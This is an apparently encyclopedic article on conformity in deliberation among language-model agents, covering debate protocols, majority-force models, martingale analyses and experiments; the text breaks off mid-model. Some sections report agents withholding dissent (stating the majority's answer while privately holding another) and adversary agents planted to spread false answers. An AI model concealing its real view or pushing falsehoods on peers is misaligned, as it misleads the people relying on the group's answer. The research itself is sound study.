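# Anti-conformity and novelty weighting in deliberation among language models

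## What is conformity in a group of language models?

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Developers can have several copies of one model, or several different models, discuss a question before the group settles on an answer. Each participant is called an agent, and the others are its peers. Conformity occurs when an agent changes its answer toward its peers' answer because they hold it. Anti-conformity is a tendency to oppose the majority or to resist changing one's answer at all. Researchers also use the word for techniques that reduce conformity. One such technique, novelty weighting, gives a message more influence the less it repeats earlier messages.

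Conformity can lead an agent to the correct answer, since majorities are often right. The most important measure for a group that answers questions is truth-tracking, which is how often its final answer matches the known correct answer. A technique that makes agents change their answers less often can leave truth-tracking unchanged or lower it.

The discussion procedure is recent. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several instances of a model answer a question separately, then showed each instance the others' responses and asked for an updated answer. With three instances of a ChatGPT model and two rounds, accuracy on arithmetic problems was about 82%, compared with 67% for a single instance. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues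 (2024) had agents argue "tit for tat" while a judge managed the exchange and produced the final solution. They wanted to fix a weakness of models that review their own work, which is that once a model is confident in a solution, further reflection yields no new ideas, even when the solution is wrong. Both procedures are called multi-agent debate, though many such debates are closer to discussions.

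### One discussion, step by step

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) describe the usual protocol in *Debate or Vote*, and ran it mainly with five agents. Each agent first answers alone. In each later round, all agents simultaneously receive the question again with their peers' responses from the previous round, and answer anew. After the last round, a majority vote picks the most frequent answer.

Du and colleagues used a multiple-choice question about a cube as an illustration. Each face carries a positive integer, each corner carries the product of the three faces that meet there, and the eight products add up to 1001. The choices for the sum of the six integers are 18, 13, 1001 and 31. Adding the integers on each pair of opposite faces gives three sums, and multiplying these sums together gives the total of the corner products, 1001. Since 1001 is 7 × 11 × 13, the three sums are 7, 11 and 13, and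 the answer is 31.

Suppose that two of five agents work this out, while the other three add 7 and 11, forget the 13 and answer 18. In the second round, each correct agent reads three responses for 18 and one for 31. In the shorter of their two prompts, Du and colleagues then ask for an update "based off the opinion of other agents". An agent that checks the reasoning will find the missing 13, and if even one of the three mistaken agents does so, the correct answer gains a 3–2 majority. An agent that follows the majority will switch to 18. Once one correct agent has switched, the other sees 18 from all four peers, and the discussion can easily end in a unanimous wrong answer.

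A vote on the first answers would also have been wrong, by three to two. The discussion ended the group's chance to correct the error and removed the disagreement that a user might have taken as a warning.

Choi and colleagues model the head-counting agent mathematically. Each agent has a weight for every option and chooses an option with probability equal to its share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an option's weight for every response that chose it, including its own, regardless of the reasons given. For example, an agent that starts with a weight of 2 on the right answer, 31, and 1 on the wrong answer, 18, has a two-in-three chance of answering 31. If two agents, including this one, answer 31 in the first round and three answer 18, its weights become 4 and 4, and it is equally likely to give either answer. If one of the two then switches to 18, the next round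 brings the weights to 5 and 8, and the probability of answering 31 falls to 38%.

Real agents read each other's reasons at least some of the time. In a transcript from Du and colleagues, two agents work out how many gems are in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One answers 225 and the other, correctly, 595. After reading its peer's derivation, the first agent corrects the number of rubies but still gets the emeralds wrong, and answers 560. A round later it answers 595, but this last message only declares agreement with the peer and contains no new working, so it is hard to tell whether the agent corrected its mistake or just went along. Du and colleagues found their agents rather "agreeable" and suspected that training on human feedback was the cause.

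### Why independent answers help, and what copying removes

The case for asking several agents instead of one rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement of it, which assumes that voters choose between two options, that each voter is right with the same probability above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is correct rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty.

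For five agents that are each right 70% of the time, the sum is short. All five are right in 16.8% of cases, exactly four in 36.0% and exactly three in 30.9%. Together that makes 83.7%, so the majority is right about 84% of the time, nearly 14 points better than any member. (With four options the figure is a floor, because two correct agents can win if the other three scatter over different wrong answers.)

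Copying reduces this gain. If four of the agents always copy the fifth, the group effectively has one vote and is right 70% of the time. The encyclopedia describes a milder model, in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some fixed probability. If that probability is one half for our five agents, the majority is right about 73% of the time. Most of the gain is lost, even though the followers still answer independently half the time. Agents that share training and evidence may also make the same errors without copying anyone, which lowers the figure further.

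Moving to the majority has a different effect from copying one leader. If five agents answer independently and each then adopts the most common answer, each agent's accuracy rises from 70% to 84%. The group's accuracy stays at 84% because its majority answer doesn't change. This kind of conformity doesn't harm the vote, but it rules out any improvement. The five-agent vote fails in 16.3% of all cases, and exactly two agents are right in 13.2% of all cases. So in about four out of five failures, persuading one more agent would give the group a correct majority.

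### Conformity, independence and anti-conformity

An obvious remedy is to make agents resist the majority, but an agent can do this either by opposing the majority or by judging independently of it. *Proposal of a Double Diamond Model of Social Response* (Nail, Di Domenico and MacDonald, 2013) describes how social psychologists came to separate the two. One early model placed responses to a group on a single line, with conformity at one end, anti-conformity at the other and independence in the middle. The psychologist Richard Willis replaced the line with two dimensions, most fully in his "diamond" model of 1965. The first runs from agreeing with the group to opposing it, and the second concerns whether the response depends on the group at all. Conformity and anti-conformity are both forms of dependence, because a person who always contradicts the group needs to know its position just as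 much as a person who always follows it.

An earlier experiment shows how to tell independence from anti-conformity. Willis and Hollander (1963), in *An Experimental Study of Three Response Modes in Social Influence Situations*, had 36 students judge whether each of 100 lines was longer or shorter than a stated length, see a partner's supposed answer, and judge again. The experimenters fixed the partner's answers in advance so that they agreed with the student's first judgment half the time. Those agreements are needed because independent and anti-conforming students both keep their answers when the partner disagrees, and only the anti-conforming students switch when the partner agrees.

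Willis and Hollander scored net conformity as the share of disagreements in which the student moved to the partner's answer, minus the share of agreements in which the student moved away. Students who believed their partner was competent averaged 0.54, those who believed they were competent themselves averaged 0.08, and those whose partner seemed nearly always wrong averaged −0.14. In that last group, the students who most often opposed their partner tended to rate the partner "extremely helpful". The rating was reasonable, because on a two-way choice a reliably wrong partner is as informative as a reliably right one. It also follows that leaning against the majority in every case helps only where majorities are usually wrong.

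The fourth corner of Willis's diamond represents someone who changes their answer at every opportunity, whatever others think. Language models do this to a small extent, though some psychologists thought it odd behavior. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), models changed 8.8% of their answers when asked again without seeing any peers' answers. An experiment that counts every change of answer as conformity will therefore overstate conformity.

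Willis used "independence" to mean giving zero weight to what the group expects. An agent that never changes its answer would fully meet this definition, so it needs amending for a group that seeks the truth. In such a group, independence must mean judging each peer's claim on its merits, whether or not the majority agrees with it. An independent agent ignores how many peers answer 18, but still corrects its own sum when one of them points out the 13.

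### Why wrong peers alone are a poor test

Many experiments on conformity copy Solomon Asch, who in the early 1950s had people judge the lengths of lines after confederates had unanimously given a wrong answer. His subjects went along about 32% of the time. The version in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) gives a model the answers of seven earlier participants, who all chose the same wrong letter, and asks it to choose a letter. This measures how far a model conforms to a unanimous group, but it is much less useful for judging a remedy, as a comparison of three idealised agents shows.

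| Agent | Starts right, peers wrong | Starts wrong, peers right |
|---|---|---|
| Conforming | Switches to the wrong answer | Switches to the right answer |
| Stubborn | Keeps the right answer | Keeps the wrong answer |
| Independent | Keeps the right answer | Switches if the reasons hold up |

If a test includes only wrong peers, the stubborn agent and the independent agent behave identically, and a technique that taught a model to ignore everybody would score perfectly. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) criticizes earlier work on remedies for this flaw and tests each method with both correct and incorrect peers. It measures resistance, the share of an agent's correct answers that it keeps when its peers are wrong, and receptivity, the share of its wrong answers that it corrects when its peers are right. The stubborn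 agent has a resistance of 100% and a receptivity of zero, and the conforming agent has the reverse.

In the five-agent example, deliberation doesn't make the group more accurate if no agent ever changes its answer, or if every agent adopts the first majority's answer. In both cases the final majority answer is the same as the first, which is right 84% of the time.

### Going along for information or for approval

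An agent may follow its peers for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not address another. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes informational from normative influence, a distinction psychologists still use. Under informational influence, people accept what another person says as evidence about reality. Under normative influence, they conform to another person's expectations and may say things they do not believe.

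Deutsch and Gerard varied Asch's test to study normative conformity. Students who sat face to face with the confederates made an average of 7.1 errors in the confederates' direction, out of a possible 24, compared with 5.9 for students who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button. When the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, the average behind partitions rose to 12.5. Students who first wrote their own judgment on a sheet of paper averaged fewer than three errors, with or without partitions.

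Experiments can test whether a language model's answers shift when the prompt describes a social situation, without settling whether the model can want approval. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) told six models that they preferred, say, an apple to a banana as a room decoration, that other participants preferred the banana, and that the ballot was either named or anonymous. Four of the six sided with their peers more often on the named ballot. A fifth, GPT-5.1, did so once the prompt added that the vote would affect later evaluations or that the group would go on working together. The experiment does not measure accuracy, since neither fruit is the correct answer, but it shows that wording with no bearing on the merits of the options can change a model's vote.

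Someone who conforms for approval can still privately hold a different answer. Nail and colleagues note that in one of Asch's studies, the error rate fell from 36.7% in public to 12.5% in private. The equivalent among agents is withholding, where an agent states the majority's answer in the discussion but gives a different one when asked in private. When agents withhold, the group still contains the correct answer, and a designer may be able to recover it.

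### Where a designer can intervene

Choi and colleagues write an agent's next answer as a function of the question and the responses it can see, and the group's answer as a function of all the agents' final answers. A designer can therefore intervene at four points.

- The agent's instructions or training determine how it reacts to disagreement. Du and colleagues already noticed that prompts which made agents more "stubborn" led to longer debates and better final answers.
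- The designer also controls what an agent sees. A discussion can hide who said what or how many peers hold each answer, or show each agent only some of its peers.
- Messages need not all weigh the same. In the cube example, a third response of 18 with the same faulty sum is a confirmation: it supports an answer already on the table and adds no reason or fact. The first mention of the missing 13 is a novel objection, a reason against the leading answer that the discussion did not yet contain. A head count gives each of them one vote.
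- Finally, there is the decision rule, the procedure that turns the agents' answers into one. Under majority vote the two agents that answer 31 lose unless they persuade a third, however good their argument. A judge who reads the arguments, or a rule that takes more than the count into account, could side with them.

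## How strongly do language models conform to one another?

The simplest way to measure conformity is to show an agent only its peers' choices. *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, *Science Advances*, August 2026) did this with ten models. Each group had up to 1,000 agents and began evenly split between two options with meaningless names such as "k" and "z". One agent at a time read a list of every other agent's random name and current choice, then replied with the option it wanted to support. It had no memory of earlier turns and was not shown its own current choice. The prompt did not ask the agents to agree.

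Many groups agreed anyway. An earlier version of the study, *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (2024), describes the pull of the majority with a single number, the "majority force" β. Let m be the lead of one option, meaning the share of agents that support it minus the share that support the other. The probability that an agent chooses that option is then about

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

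where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. An agent with β = 0 tosses a coin, and one with a very large β always joins the majority. In a group split 60 to 40, m is 0.2, so an agent with β = 1 joins the larger side 60% of the time and an agent with β = 3.5 does so 80% of the time. The curve fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which leaned slightly against small majorities.

The tipping point is β = 1. There, an agent that faces a narrow majority joins it about as often as the majority's own share of the group, so a small lead does not grow. Above 1, the agent joins more often than that, and leads that arise by chance grow. Unanimity requires a still higher β, because every agent sometimes goes against the majority. De Marzo and colleagues put the required β at about half the natural logarithm of the number of agents, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

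In simulations with 50 agents, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For most models, the majority force (an agent's tendency to adopt the majority opinion) weakened as the group grew, which limited how large a group could still agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, while groups of 1,000 Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents could still agree. Debates usually involve a dozen agents or fewer, which for most models is in the range where the majority force is strongest.

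The ten models date from 2023 and the first half of 2024, and even the newest had been out for more than two years when the study appeared. More capable models generally maintained agreement in larger groups, but the study can't show whether that trend continued in newer models.

The choice also had no correct answer. An agent loses nothing by copying the majority on "k" or "z", so the experiment measures how much the number of peers choosing each option influences a model that has no other information. Even a slight preference of the model's own can change the result. When De Marzo and colleagues named the options "yes" and "no", the models favored "yes" so strongly that even unanimous peers did not always sway them. A follow-up by De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studies choices that matter and finds that conformity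 can hold a population of agents in a stable misaligned state, at odds with human values, although each agent is aligned on its own. De Marzo told ScienceAlert, a science news site, that reversing the conditions behind such a shift "does not simply undo it".

### Peer pressure and second thoughts

When questions do have correct answers, an experimenter has to separate the answers that changed because of peers from those that would have changed anyway. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* does this with a matched control. Five GPT-4o agents first answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers subjects from law to physics. They disagreed on 1,048 questions, and 1,040 of those had complete data, which gives 5,200 cases of one agent facing one question. Each case then branched into three separate calls, all starting from the agent's first answer. In the first, the agent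 reconsidered without seeing its peers' responses. In the second, it saw their answers, and in the third, it saw their answers and reasoning.

The agents changed 37.0% of their answers when reflecting alone, 46.9% after seeing their peers' answers without the reasoning, and 50.6% after seeing both. Most of the changes therefore did not require peers. Of the 2,436 changes that followed answers without reasoning, 55.1% came from agents that had also changed their answer when reflecting alone, though not always to the same answer. Another 39.4% met a strict definition of conformity, in which the agent kept its answer when reflecting alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing it. In the remaining 5.5%, the agent switched to an answer that nobody had given.

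Strict conformity occurred in 960 of the 3,277 cases in which the agent had kept its answer on reflection, a rate of 29.3%. In a study of 23 models, the main reported rate was 22.8% on MMLU, the easier test from which MMLU-Pro derives. The 29.3% rate applies only where agents initially disagreed. Strict conformity changed just under 4% of all 24,500 first answers.

The control is imprecise because it rests on a single call. An agent whose answer varies between identical calls may keep its answer on reflection and then switch by chance in the next call, which inflates the rate. It may also switch by chance on reflection and so drop out of the count, even if its peers would have changed its answer. Such variation is common. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o gave different answers in 22.4% of pairs of identical first calls. The wording of the request also matters.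 GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked simply to answer again and 16.7% when asked to "reconsider".

How often an agent adopted a peer's answer depended heavily on how many of its four peers shared its first answer. The table covers agents that kept their answer on reflection. It gives the share of initially correct agents that adopted a peer's wrong answer, and the share of initially wrong agents that adopted a peer's correct one.

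| Peers who share the agent's answer | Right to wrong, bare answers | Right to wrong, with reasoning | Wrong to right, bare answers | Wrong to right, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% | 95.9% | 60.1% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 61.3% | 47.9% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 24.9% | 34.0% | 43.5% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 6.5% | 18.9% | 14.8% |

A correct agent with no supporters almost always abandoned its answer after reading its peers' reasoning. But agents with at least one supporter abandoned wrong answers more often than correct ones, which would not be expected if they only counted how many peers held each answer. The wrong-to-right columns understate how often agents abandoned wrong answers, because an agent that starts wrong can also switch to a different wrong answer.

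Conformity by the strict definition helped about as often as it hurt. Of the 960 cases, 349 went from wrong to correct, 295 from correct to wrong and 316 from one wrong answer to another. Compared with reflection alone, reading peers' reasoning corrected 107 majority answers and made 107 others wrong, so the majority was right on 77.35% of all questions either way.

These figures come from one model, and others behave differently. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed only 12% of its answers when it reflected alone, and about 22% of the agents that kept their answers then conformed to their peers. For Qwen3-Plus, the corresponding figures were 74% and about 39%. Qwen3-Plus changed fewer answers after seeing its peers' answers (48%) than after reflecting alone, so seeing them seems to have made it less likely to change its own.

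### Does the agent weigh its peers' reasons?

An agent that changes its answer because of its peers may still have worked through their reasoning and found it sound. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) examined when the agent decides to change. They ran debates among three copies of a model and compared them with reflection over the same number of rounds. For each response in which an agent changed its answer, they interrupted the agent after it had read the messages but before it had written any reasoning, and forced it to answer immediately.

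In debates among copies of Qwen3.5-9B, this immediate answer already matched the agent's eventual new answer in 65.4% of changes, compared with 22.3% in reflection. The gap was similar for Gemma-4-E4B (48.5% versus 12.6%) and smaller for Llama-3.1-8B (52.4% versus 35.4%). Filling the pause with neutral text as long as the agent's reasoning left the gap in Qwen3.5-9B nearly unchanged, so the extra length doesn't explain it.

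The reasoning that an agent writes after reading its peers is therefore weak evidence of why it changed its answer. But the agent did not necessarily just follow the number of peers who gave each answer. It had also read their arguments, which Batra and colleagues found generally influenced agents more than the answers alone. The agent may have judged those arguments well or badly. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* suggests that agents are easily misled by false ones. In cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed susceptible, it adopted a single peer's wrong answer 64% of the time when the answer was stated alone and 87% of the time when it came with a plausible false explanation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus followed the same wrong answers less often, but they too did so most often when given the false explanation.

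Batra and colleagues found that debate improved group accuracy over a plain vote by about one percentage point in two models and by less in the third. Debate also made unanimous wrong answers more common than reflection did in all three models, by 3.1 to 7.4 points. A user who treats unanimity as a sign of reliability would be misled more often after a debate than before one.

### Public statements and private answers

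Some of the influence on an agent has nothing to do with reasons, as the named ballots in Bito and colleagues' fruit vote showed. The experiment also tested informational influence. Five of the six models followed their peers more often when the prompt added that the peers had seen the room and noted its wall color and lighting. The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, did not respond to the named ballot either. Models also respond to who a peer is, and four of the six followed a speaker more readily after reading that others had backed that speaker before.

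Bito and colleagues then examined the internal activations of Llama 3.1 70B, the numbers the model computes while producing a reply. Naming the ballot and giving the peers better information shifted these numbers in different directions through roughly the first 25 layers. The analysis is preliminary and covers only one model, but it is consistent with the two influences working through different mechanisms. If they do, a remedy for one might not reduce the other.

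If agents conformed only for approval, they would still give their own answers in private. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) note in *Believed but Not Said* that earlier experiments with language models mostly found this pattern, including one in which agents withheld their dissent. Their own experiment found the reverse. Ten copies of a model discussed a factual question, such as who wrote *The Kraken Wakes*, for 16 rounds. One or three of them were adversaries instructed to keep asserting a plausible false answer, in this case Muriel Spark instead of John Wyndham. After every round, the researchers asked each ordinary agent for its answer in a separate call and never showed the reply to the other agents.

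Across six models, only 0.6% of ordinary agents ended with the false answer when there was no adversary. One adversary raised the share to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. With three adversaries, agents gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. In the discussion, agents that privately held the false answer mostly ignored the false claim or hedged. Those that still held the true answer contradicted the claim in 62% of their turns, so they left some of their disagreement unvoiced.

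The private question asked for an answer based on the agent's knowledge and the discussion, so an agent might have just reported what the group seemed to think. Huang and colleagues checked this by asking again for the agent's own view, and 86% of the false answers stayed the same. The public figure is less certain because another language model judged whether each message endorsed the claim, and it may have missed implicit endorsements.

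The adversaries were always outnumbered, so this experiment differs from a test of majority pressure. Their influence spread through the agents they converted. In any one round, an agent that did not yet hold the false answer had a 9% chance of adopting it if no other ordinary agent had done so, and a 66% chance if five or more had. Knowing the facts beforehand gave little protection. On one of the three question sets, the models Hy3 and GPT-OSS-120B each knew 85% of the answers before the discussion, but Hy3 ended with the false answer on 25% of those questions and GPT-OSS-120B on 80%.

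The result is discouraging for designers who hope to recover a correct minority by polling agents in private. Private answers showed how far the error had spread, but many agents had already dropped their correct answers.

### Juries that barely move

Other groups have the opposite problem. *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) recreated the jury of the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which eleven jurors vote to convict a young man of murder and a single dissenter gradually persuades them to acquit. Each of the twelve agents received the case file and one juror's biases, speaking style, initial vote and list of arguments to raise. The agents voted after every twelve turns. A run ended with a unanimous vote, or with a hung jury if three votes in a row brought no change.

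Ersoz ran the trial with GPT-4o and with Llama-4-Scout, three times under each of three sets of instructions. Seventeen of the 18 juries hung, and one Llama-4-Scout jury without assigned votes acquitted. GPT-4o juries averaged about one changed vote per run under every set of instructions. Llama-4-Scout juries averaged 2.0 with the standard prompt, 3.3 without assigned votes, and 6.0 with instructions to weigh all the evidence and update their position if a counter-argument was sound.

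The lone dissenting juror failed to persuade the other eleven, but no run ended in a unanimous conviction either. A strong pull toward the majority would have brought the dissenter over and produced one. The agents quoted most of the evidence in every run and rarely referred to one another's points.

Ersoz attributes the difference between the models to GPT-4o's heavier training on human feedback. The experiment cannot establish this, because it compared two models that differ in many other ways and ran each condition three times. The number of hung juries also overstates how rigid the juries were, because a jury that moved from 11–1 to 6–6 would still hang. The film's story has no verified verdict, so the experiment cannot show whether the more rigid juries were less accurate.

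### Why the same model yields in one setting and holds out in another

GPT-4o conformed strongly in some settings and weakly in others. It agreed on meaningless options in groups of up to about 80, changed half of its answers to disputed exam questions after reading its peers' responses, and hardly changed its position as a juror. A fixed level of conformity cannot explain all three results, so the settings must account for much of the difference.

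The studies differ in how firmly the prompt ties the agent to a position. De Marzo and colleagues left the agent's own choice out of the list, while Ersoz wrote it into the agent's character along with the arguments for it. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, took a middle course by reminding the agent of its previous yes-or-no answer and stating what percentage of its peers disagreed. Agents kept their answers when disagreement was low, then switched abruptly once it passed a threshold. Gemini 1.5 Flash switched only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, whereas GPT-4o-mini could switch when only a minority did. An agent with a high threshold therefore looks stubborn or compliant depending on the size of the majority the experimenter shows it.

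The settings also differ in how much information peers can add. When the options are meaningless, the peers' choices are the only information available. On an obscure question of fact, an agent that is unsure of its memory has little else to check a peer's confident claim against. But every juror had the whole case file from the start, so a colleague's speech seldom contained new facts.

Finally, some prompts invite a change of mind and others discourage it. The word "reconsider" nearly doubled the rate at which GPT-4o changed its answers on GPQA-Diamond, while a juror given a list of arguments to raise is told to keep making its case. Ersoz tested both explanations that concern the prompt, by removing the assigned votes and by asking for open-mindedness. Each edit made Llama-4-Scout more likely to change its vote, but neither had that effect on GPT-4o. The juror role itself may have kept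 GPT-4o from changing its vote, or the model may respond less to such instructions. These juries needed agents that could be persuaded, so an instruction to resist the majority would have addressed the wrong problem.

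## When does discussion correct a wrong majority, and when does it not?

A vote on the agents' first answers is already right whenever the correct answer starts with a majority. Discussion can beat that vote only by correcting wrong outcomes, and it loses ground whenever it overturns a correct one. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, express this as an identity:

gain over the vote = H·R + N·I − V·L

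H is the share of questions on which the majority is wrong but at least one agent has the correct answer, and R is the fraction of these that discussion corrects. N is the share on which no agent starts with the correct answer, and I is the fraction of these on which the group finds it. V is the share on which the vote is right, and L is the fraction of these on which discussion changes the answer to a wrong one.

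For five agents that are each right 70% of the time on two-way questions, V is 83.7% and H is 16.1%. If discussion corrected 30% of the cases in H and spoiled 5% of those in V, it would gain 4.8 points and lose 4.2. At a spoilage rate of 6%, it would lose 5.0 points and do worse than the vote. Correct majorities are about five times as common as wrong ones here, so a low spoilage rate can cancel the gains from a much higher correction rate.

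Two mathematical models describe what determines whether discussion corrects a wrong majority. In the first, agents only count answers, and discussion leaves each agent's expected accuracy unchanged. In the second, the outcome depends on how often dissenters speak up and how others respond.

### Why counting answers leads nowhere on average

The first model is the head-counting agent of Choi and colleagues. It gives each option a weight, and these weights, α, are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to one. In each round, the agent draws a list θ from Dirichlet(α), then draws its answer from θ. The first draw represents the agent's uncertainty, and the second represents the randomness in a language model's text generation. The agent's belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight.

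Each round of counting changes the weights as follows:

α(new) = α(old) + c,

where c lists the number of responses for each option. This is the correct Bayesian update for an agent that treats every response as one more draw from the distribution it is trying to learn.

The cube example, in which an agent with a weight of 2 on the right answer and 1 on the wrong one became less and less likely to be right, shows one unlucky sequence of answers. On average, the agent's belief in the right answer stays at two thirds. If five such agents answer, 3⅓ of them will be right on average, which brings the expected weight on the right answer to 5⅓ out of 8. The belief rises to 87.5% if all five are right and falls to 37.5% if only one is.

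In general, let p be an agent's belief in the correct answer, S its total weight, n the number of responses it reads (its own included) and p̄ the average belief of the agents that wrote them. The expected belief after the update is

E[p(new)] = (S·p + n·p̄) / (S + n).

If p̄ equals p, the right-hand side reduces to p. The process is then a martingale, meaning that the expected next value equals the present one whatever has happened so far, as with a gambler's money in a fair game. Any single discussion can still move far in either direction.

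The theorem concerns the individual agent, and a group does slightly worse if it votes after the discussion rather than before. In the example, a vote on the five first answers is right 79.0% of the time. After one round of counting, each agent is still right two thirds of the time, but the vote is right only 75.7% of the time. All five agents have now read the same responses, so an unlucky first round misleads them together. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loss of effective voters. In its formula, five agents whose answers have a correlation of 0.25 are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones.

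### Which assumption does the work?

The proof requires that p̄ equal p, so an agent must believe in the correct answer exactly as much as the agents it reads do on average. This holds for identical agents that all read one another, which is the most common arrangement. It can fail when agents read only some of their peers. Choi and colleagues give the example of four agents in a ring, each reading itself and its two neighbors. Each starts with as much weight on the correct answer as on all the wrong ones combined, and only one answers correctly. After the update, that agent and its neighbors each have 40% belief in the correct answer, and the agent opposite has 20%.

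From there, the expected belief of the opposite agent rises and that of the two neighbors falls. But the expected average over all four stays at 35%, so breaking the condition shifts belief between agents without moving the group toward the truth.

The counting rule matters more, because it ignores the reasons behind each response. An agent that could recognize a sound derivation would give it extra weight, which would raise the expected belief.

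### What the experiments showed

Choi and colleagues compared debate with a plain vote on seven sets of questions, using five copies of a model. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1% accuracy, two rounds of debate in which every agent read all the others' responses reached 73.8%, and a vote without debate reached 76.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the best debate arrangement averaged 69.9% and the vote 72.4%. Longer debates generally did worse, with Qwen2.5-7B falling to 70.5% after five rounds.

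After two rounds, Qwen's debate score trailed the vote because of one task, arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and debate 76%. Across the other six tasks, debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. The two methods also scored within about a point of each other when three GPT-4 agents debated for two rounds on four of the tasks.

Some earlier studies may have found larger benefits from debate because the program that extracted the final answer from each agent's text missed some correct ones. On school mathematics problems, debate scored 75% and the vote 67% with the extraction method of Du and colleagues. When Choi and colleagues told agents to put the answer in a fixed format, debate scored 89% and the vote 94%.

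Choi and colleagues also plotted the agents' average accuracy from round to round and described the lines as essentially flat, as expected under a martingale. The lines are flat for several tasks, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49% in the first round of debate to 40% in the fifth. The plots also leave out the agents' accuracy before they first read one another. On arithmetic, that first reading lowered the Qwen agents' accuracy from 81% to 54%. The martingale is therefore better understood as a baseline than as an accurate description of how real agents behave.

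With some models, debate does better than a vote. Zhao and colleagues found no upward drift in accuracy when copies of Qwen2.5-3B debated, but they found a lasting gain over the vote with the newer Qwen3-4B. On eight sets of questions, debate among Qwen3-4B agents averaged 74.8%, against 71.6% for a vote over 20 separate answers. Most of that difference came from one set of 60 questions on morality, where accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. The other seven sets gained 0.8 percentage points on average.

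### Tilting the balance toward the truth

Choi and colleagues tested how much a bias toward correct answers could improve debate by locking in an agent's answer once it was correct. After five rounds, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 83% accuracy, compared with 71% for ordinary debate. Real systems don't have the answer key, so the researchers also tested two variants that used the majority answer instead. In one, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority, and in the other they adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both averaged 76.3% after two rounds, three points above ordinary debate but slightly below the majority vote. More conformity made debate more accurate here, mostly by preserving majority answers that were already correct.

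Liu and colleagues put the missing ingredient into the equations. Their agent adds the counts and then a further amount of weight, m, according to its own check of the arguments, which they call private critique. Its expected belief changes by

δ / (S + m + n), where δ = (expected critique weight on the correct answer) − m·p.

The formula above gives each response a weight of one, but the agent can also scale its peers' counts up or down. Suppose the agent from the cube example adds one unit of weight to whichever answer its check favors. If the check picks the right answer 80% of the time, δ is 0.13 and the belief rises by 1.5 points in the round. If the check is right only 60% of the time, the belief falls by 0.7 points, because the check is less reliable than the belief it modifies, even though it is usually right.

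The benefit also shrinks as the discussion goes on. The total weight S grows every round, so the same critique moves the belief less each time. Liu and colleagues show that even a steady advantage guarantees only growth that is logarithmic in the number of rounds. The agents' answers also become more alike. Together these effects could explain why accuracy often peaks early and then declines.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Choi's result with a 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues, in which debate can outperform the vote if at least one agent starts with a correct response. In Hu's model, agents treat each response as evidence about an underlying concept. Hu and colleagues assume that the correct response fits the true concept better than it fits any rival concept, so it carries more weight from the outset. The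 theorem is therefore consistent with the same account, despite its opposite conclusion. Real agents may not recognize a correct response, however, since GPT-4o readily accepted plausible false explanations.

Other authors look for the asymmetry outside the agents' judgment. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) interprets the martingale result as applying to agents with identical inputs, so it gives agents different evidence. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that confidence scores can also create an upward drift if correct agents tend to be more confident.

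Zhao and colleagues model how much stronger a minority's evidence must be for its answer to win. They score each answer by adding its prior weight, the number of agents that gave it, and the weight of any evidence that verifies it. If three agents answer 18, two answer 31, and the priors are equal, 31 wins only if its evidence outweighs the evidence for 18 by more than one agent's vote.

### A model with a tipping point

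When agents average what they hear, small changes in their behavior produce small changes in the outcome. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) shows this for a related averaging model and notes that a small change can tip the outcome only if the model includes something abrupt, such as a majority rule. The second model has such a rule.

In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide an agent's position into a private answer and a public statement, each either right or wrong. In every round the agent looks at the majority among the statements it can see. If that majority agrees with its private answer, the agent states that answer. If not, it takes one of two courses:

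- With probability c, the withholding rate, it states the majority's answer. It then also adopts that answer privately with probability a, the internalization rate.
- Otherwise it states its own answer.

An agent that states its own answer may reconsider it, whether or not the majority agrees. The probability that it reconsiders is ρ times the share of visible statements that disagree with it. If it does, it reaches the correct answer with probability r.

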